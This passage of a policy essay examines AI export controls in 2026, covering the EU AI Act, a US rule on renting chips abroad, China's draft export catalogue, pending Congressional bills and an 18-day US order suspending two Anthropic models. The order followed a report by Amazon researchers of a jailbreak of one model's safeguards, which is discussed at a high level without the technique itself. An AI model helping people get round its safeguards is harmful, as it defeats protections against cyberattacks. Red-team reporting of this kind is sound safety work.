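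Both of the EU AI Act's main tools are weaker for open models. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but a recall would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The training threshold also misses later models that need less computation, such as Kimi K2.5, whose estimated $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations are a little over half the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, but it would first have to identify the model.

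The United States, by contrast, reportedly exempts American open-weight models from its federal testing framework of August 2026, which followed an executive order of 2 June. If the aim is to catch models that could help terrorists or criminals, the exemption is misplaced, because a mistake with an open model is harder to correct than one with a hosted model. The exemption makes more sense as help for American developers who compete with Chinese open models.

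### Renting restricted chips abroad

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

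Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence as well, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries if they report their imports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must do this monthly. If a data centre operator refuses to tell a supplier who its customers are, the supplier must assume the chips are for a prohibited use.

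The limit on rented computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

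which is close to TechCrunch's figure of about 750, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a Chinese developer rented 750 H100s and used 40% of their top speed, it could do the training for another Kimi K2.5 in

$$\frac{5.8\times10^{24}}{750\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx1.9\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}\approx 7\text{ months}$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take more than ten years, so the limit would stop a developer from training a frontier model on rented computing power but not from reproducing a model from the previous year. The developer could also rent below the limit from several unlinked data centres. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share their work, which makes it harder to split one large training run between them.

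BIS says that such computing power could help companies build models for military and intelligence work. Its examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberespionage and disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it doesn't think they pose the same threat.

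The dangers on this list could come from states or small groups, but whether the rule applies depends only on where a company has its headquarters. A criminal group with a front company in Germany could rent the same chips without anyone needing a licence. The rule therefore mainly targets rival states, even though weapons of mass destruction are the first danger on the list.

The rule's many references to "super intelligence" are not about extinction either. An executive order requires BIS to use the term for all AI.

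It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover sales of computing power, because the seller sent nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It now claims that the 2023 rule always covered such sales, which would put many past deals in breach. Morrison Foerster calls claims of this kind "contestable".

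According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually announce this about their own regulations, and WilmerHale reads the disclosure as a sign that the government was divided. The new rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's general control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), only five months after the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to get licences for two particular models.

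### China's draft export catalogue

China has proposed export restrictions that cover AI models. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a list of 40 technologies whose export they want to ban or license. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other seventeen, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model reached $10^{26}$ training operations or two trillion parameters, or held a leading position in the world. Shivam, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a leading position as a place in the top ten of relevant rankings. The control would cover finished weights, checkpoints (copies saved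 during training), source code and training methods.

Ranking models is a strange way to measure their danger. The tenth-best model in the world would need a licence even if it were harmless, and a model could stop needing one because ten others had overtaken it, even though it would still be just as useful to a terrorist. Rankings make more sense if the aim is to keep a technological lead.

Other parts of the list address specific harms. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the proposed export bans cover AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Tools that use AI to find software flaws would need a licence, since defenders use them too. The ministries would also ban the export of some technology for working with pathogens.

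Other parts protect Chinese data. They would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", even if the data never left the country. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need an export licence unless either the data was legally public, or it made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer met several other conditions.

The controls would not cover hosted services or small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. Installing a controlled model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. In published answers to reporters, the ministry said a company could get an automatic licence if it installed the model on its own cloud abroad, where the risk is easier to control. These distinctions match the argument for hosted access.

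The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases too, and promises that companies could export almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. A developer might therefore have to wait for permission to give a model to one foreign company but get quick approval to release it to the whole world. If terrorists were the main concern, the ministry would have most reason to examine open-source releases closely. The ministry says it wants to support an open-source AI industry, and the outright ban on AI for malicious code would still apply to the most obviously harmful tools.

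The reasons the ministry gives in its answers to reporters are closer to the argument for restricting powerful models than those given in the American chip rules. It warns that if "non-state actors" or other malicious groups obtained AI for writing malicious code, they could endanger China and "the common security of humanity". It says AI must always remain under human control and calls on countries to cooperate on the risks of proliferation and loss of control.

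The Chinese word 失控 is less precise than its translation, "loss of control", suggests. The ministry also uses it to explain the whole list, including the controls on solar panels, where it can only mean technology getting into the wrong hands. The sentence about human control is clearer, but neither a model's number of parameters nor its ranking shows whether people can control it. A rule based on fear of losing control would also limit what Chinese companies did at home.

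The ministry says the list is routine and is not directed at any country. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, defends the list as a check on "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation". The registration already in force also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by 16 October. It only gives the government information and is not a licence. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new controls as a proposal.

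### What Congress may add

American lawmakers are worried about Chinese models as well as Chinese access to chips. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak reports that they made twelve recommendations, including banning these models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

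The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and whose leading model is based on one from Moonshot. They did not establish that the use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three. They based their case on future risks: dependence on Chinese suppliers, dangers that ordinary tests might miss, and the copying of American models by distillation.

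Garbarino and Moolenaar also want a national effort to develop American open-weight models. So they do not oppose the spread of powerful models if the models are American. A terrorist could download an American open model as easily as a Chinese one, so this recommendation makes sense only if the main danger is Chinese influence.

The Trump administration has been more cautious than the committees. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using it without a new restriction that might anger businesses or the Chinese government. One of the US government's own websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

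Congress is closer to passing new limits on chips. By 4 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales to China, and to other countries of concern, of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
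- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The Match Act** would further limit sales of chipmaking tools to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose the controls on foreign companies too.

At that point Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, and the details were still changing, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version of the AI Overwatch Act that would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. It connects the push for all these bills to a scandal over Nvidia and to allegations that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had helped restricted chips reach China.

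The tracking requirement would introduce location checks similar to those Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and perhaps not feasible, but at the end of November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use software that can report where its chips are. A determined smuggler might still be able to defeat the software.

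Licensing records show why some lawmakers no longer want the Commerce Department to make the decisions. By 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues report. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. The approved number is more than a thousand times the number of H100s at which the November rule's limit applies, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. Even so, it is hard to believe that the same department saw both transactions as serious military threats.

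### Military rivalry, misuse and extinction

The table lists the dangers that officials named in each text. It leaves out the House report and the defence bill because neither is law.

| Measure | What it restricts or requires | For whom | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, 2022 and 2023 | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Mainly China | Military modernisation; human rights abuses |
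| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Reports to the government; no limit on spread | Developers of the largest models | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; evasion of human control |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Advanced chips; closed weights above $10^{26}$ operations | Most of the world, in tiers | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; military use; surveillance |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed | Weapons; cyberattacks; accidents; loss of control, among others |
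| US rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that rent to certain customers | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | Weapons of all kinds; cyberattacks; theft of algorithms; disinformation |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Leading models, agents, some hacking tools | Foreign recipients | Attacks on vital systems; non-state actors; loss of control |

No government in the table justified its measure by saying that AI might cause human extinction. Some of the harms in the last column could still be catastrophic, and a pandemic from an engineered disease might kill a large part of humanity.

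Rivalry between states explains most of the choices about whom to restrict. The American chip rules sort buyers by country and mostly leave American companies alone. Misuse has become a more common reason since 2023, when the executive order mentioned that people without expertise might make weapons. But the strongest measures still do little about such people. For instance, the Diffusion Rule and China's draft are both lenient toward published weights.

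Loss of control appears in three of the texts. Biden's order and the European act address it by imposing duties on developers, which is consistent with the view that this danger begins inside the company that builds the model. But in China's draft, the ministry cites loss of control to support export limits.

The fact that these texts don't mention extinction is only weak evidence about what officials believe. The stated aims of the 2018 law behind American export controls are to protect national security and support foreign policy, so an official who feared losing control of an AI system would still have good reason to write about Chinese weapons. Claims about another country's army are also easier to support with intelligence and to defend in court than a forecast of superintelligence. And someone whose main fear was extinction would want to restrict domestic developers, which export law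 is badly suited to doing.

Governments' stated reasons are not always their real ones. China, which leads the world in solar technology, put it on the same list as malicious code and said that solar panels have uses in space and defence. They do, but the restriction would also protect a profitable business. In the United States, protests from industry and allies were enough to end the Diffusion Rule. The government would presumably have resisted them for longer if it had believed the rule was needed to prevent human extinction.

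The fear of losing control may yet have more influence on American law. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was working on a new version of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Lau and colleagues. It would require developers to disclose work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits. Its requirements would apply to frontier companies whether or not any model ever left their servers.

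## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against two finished AI models, and within hours their developer, Anthropic, withdrew both from every customer worldwide. The order lasted 18 days. Officials had to judge in an afternoon how dangerous a model was and who should lose access to it, so the episode is the closest thing yet to a practical test of the argument for restricting powerful models.

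### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

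On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way to bypass (or "jailbreak") the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

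The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models to any other country or giving any "foreign person" access to them. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

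Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, but only for users the government had approved.

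Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the most alarming account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In his letter, Lutnick raised a different concern, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

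Anthropic called the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 had found a number of software flaws for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. But in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

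Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She told Axios that the model had given the kind of help defenders need. Anthropic itself had chosen to show her the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

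Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced so far, while officials may have been worried about what it would produce next. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. It says nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June. If somebody could have turned Amazon's method into one, the government had good reason to worry even though the first results were trivial, but the government has published nothing to show that this was possible.

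The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, but the company ran its tests itself, and officials may have had information they could not release. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the existence of an emergency.

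### Two legal powers

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

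BIS gives this notice in a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before.

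The order also treated a model as controlled technology, whereas earlier controls had applied to a model's weights or source code. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that the item could be hacking tools, since some of a model's outputs might be information needed to use them. This theory could cover instructions for a cyberattack, but it would be a strange basis for blocking ordinary uses, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract.

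An even larger step was to treat remote use as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but was still pending when Lutnick wrote. The November rule on rented chips does not settle whether answering a user's question counts as exporting the model.

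For foreigners inside the United States, the government would have to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the department will argue that access amounts to a release because foreign users could distil the model. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a more practical threat than this comparison suggests, because developers have repeatedly used it. But it is a reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts rather than ban all use by foreigners.

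The order was also much broader than the rule behind it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, while Lutnick restricted people of every nationality except American. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners in the United States from controls on emerging technology because of the likely effect on American business.

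### A lawsuit with no ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking it to cancel the order. The company, based in San Jose, California, builds software that helps lawyers draft documents, and the order had cut off its developers in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", since a small firm might never catch up with its competitors. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute.

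Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the government could rely on the same theory again. A short emergency order is hard to test in court because it may end before a judge can rule.

On 18 June Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, many of which a court might have asked. The questions appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The members wanted to know the factual basis for the risk of military intelligence use, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond, what would end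 the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before the department can control an emerging technology.

Kessler answered part of that last question at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may be right about the letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the power over emerging technologies, and the lawmakers were asking about the procedure for using that power.

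### What probability did the government show?

The second premise of the restriction argument is that the harm is likely enough to justify state action. The government published no estimate of how likely an attack was, how much damage it might do or how much Fable 5 would improve an attacker's chances. The regulation's standard, "unacceptable risk", is a conclusion that doesn't give a probability. The stated danger was misuse by hackers and foreign spies, and nobody in the government appears to have based the order on extinction or loss of control.

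Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a claim about marginal risk. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, Chinese or Russian intelligence services could have used a Chinese model that no American order could reach, and denying them Fable 5 would have achieved very little. The government could have answered by showing that the bypass gave access to something only Fable 5 could do. An official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. But that describes the underlying model's full ability, and the dispute was over whether the bypass could reach it.

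### Nationality as a test of danger

If wider access makes misuse more likely, the third premise supports cutting off the people most likely to misuse the model, but nationality is a poor way to identify them. As written, the order barred a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. A foreign spy could have gained access through an American front company. Axios reports that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own.

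The order was even less suited to Mythos 5. The Amazon report described a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had fewer safeguards, so the report gave no new reason to distrust them.

The complete shutdown matched the stated danger better than the order did. If a dangerous bypass was available to anyone with an account, it made sense to close every account until Anthropic had fixed it, as officials had asked at 1 p.m. Export law let officials restrict foreigners but gave them no general power to recall a product from Americans, so the nationality rule looks like the nearest tool they had for getting the takedown. It worked only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have complied with the order while still serving American hackers.

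### What 18 days bought

The fourth premise is that governments can slow the spread for long enough to matter. Under the order, both models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published.

The main result of the 18 days was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the whole fix as a single safety filter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests, although some of this continued existing work. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass, based on how much ability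 it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

A common scale could be more useful than the filter, because officials and companies had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from an emergency. But Anthropic could probably have trained the filter and drafted the scale with Fable 5 still online. The shutdown gave the company a strong reason to hurry and removed whatever risk existed in the meantime. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls. Without that information, nobody can tell how much the delay improved safety.

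The order did not slow the spread of hacking ability in general. Anthropic had kept the weights, and the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale. Eighteen days is also much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It was long enough to fix one product but far too short for hospitals or electricity suppliers to improve their defences.

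### Who bore the cost

The fifth premise requires the restriction to do more good than harm, and the harm fell mostly on people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. American customers lost Fable 5 even though the order did not name them. Glasswing's partners, who used Mythos 5 to protect important systems, lost it for at least two weeks, and some of those affected were in allied countries. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

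Some problems continued after the order ended. The new classifier sends more harmless coding and debugging requests to the older Opus 4.8. Companies also have to prepare for the next order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that this takes more work than checking who logs in, because a firm may have built a model into its sales software or into automated agents that foreign staff and contractors use indirectly. The firm would have to find each of these connections and know the nationality of the person using it.

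Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" (Hendrix 2026: *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China but was now denying a model to its allies.

### The case for acting first

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could know how serious the bypass was. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so it had some reason not to exaggerate, and its warning came with a written report. If the bypass was as bad as Sacks believed, every hour of delay gave attackers more time, and publishing the reasons might have shown them where to look. A mistaken shutdown could be reversed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing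 to pull the model back. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as promising that this president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

An example with invented figures shows how strong this defence is, and when it runs out. Suppose a shutdown costs users $10 million a day. Suppose also that a serious flaw would create a 1% chance each day of an attack that did $10 billion of damage, and that the shutdown would prevent it. If officials think the probability that the flaw is serious is $q$, the expected saving per day is

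$$q\times0.01\times\$10\text{ billion}=q\times\$100\text{ million}$$

and the shutdown is worthwhile as long as $q$ is above 10%. An official with an alarming report from a credible company might reasonably have put it at 20% on Friday afternoon. If tests over the next few days then showed that weaker models could do the same things, $q$ might have fallen to 2%, and each further day offline would have cost five times as much as it saved.

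The need to act quickly therefore justifies the first days of the order much better than the last. Anthropic said on 12 June that other models could match the findings, and CAISI was equipped to check that claim. The government still kept the public version offline until the end of the month.

### The case against unexplained orders

The Cato Institute makes the strongest criticism. The executive did not have to publish its reasons, meet any threshold or offer an appeal, so a president could use the same power to punish a company for its opinions by calling its product dangerous. Cato goes a little too far when it says that such a company cannot turn to the courts, since Legion did sue. But a judge would have had little to examine until the government produced its evidence, and the withdrawal meant the government never had to.

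The suspicion of a hidden motive had a basis, because earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled the declaration illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government was expected to fight the ruling.

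The Pentagon case shows that a court can assess the government's evidence once the government has to hand it over. "The record is slim," Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case does not show that the June order was also retaliation, since a different department issued that order and it followed a specific technical report. Nobody outside the government knows whether the record behind the June order is more substantial.

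Officials have since treated the episode as a precedent. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's executive order of 2 June. In October Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. A voluntary scheme backed by this threat is close to what one person described to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", except that applicants under a normal licensing regime know what they have to do. A company's willingness to cooperate is also a bad measure of danger, because a company can build a safe or a hazardous model whether or not it cooperates.

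Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to create one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it, which would give every developer the same warning. A law could still let officials shut a model down at once, but make the order expire after a week unless they showed a judge their evidence, in private if necessary. Under such a law, Lutnick could have acted on the evening of 12 June, but he would have had to defend the order by 19 June.
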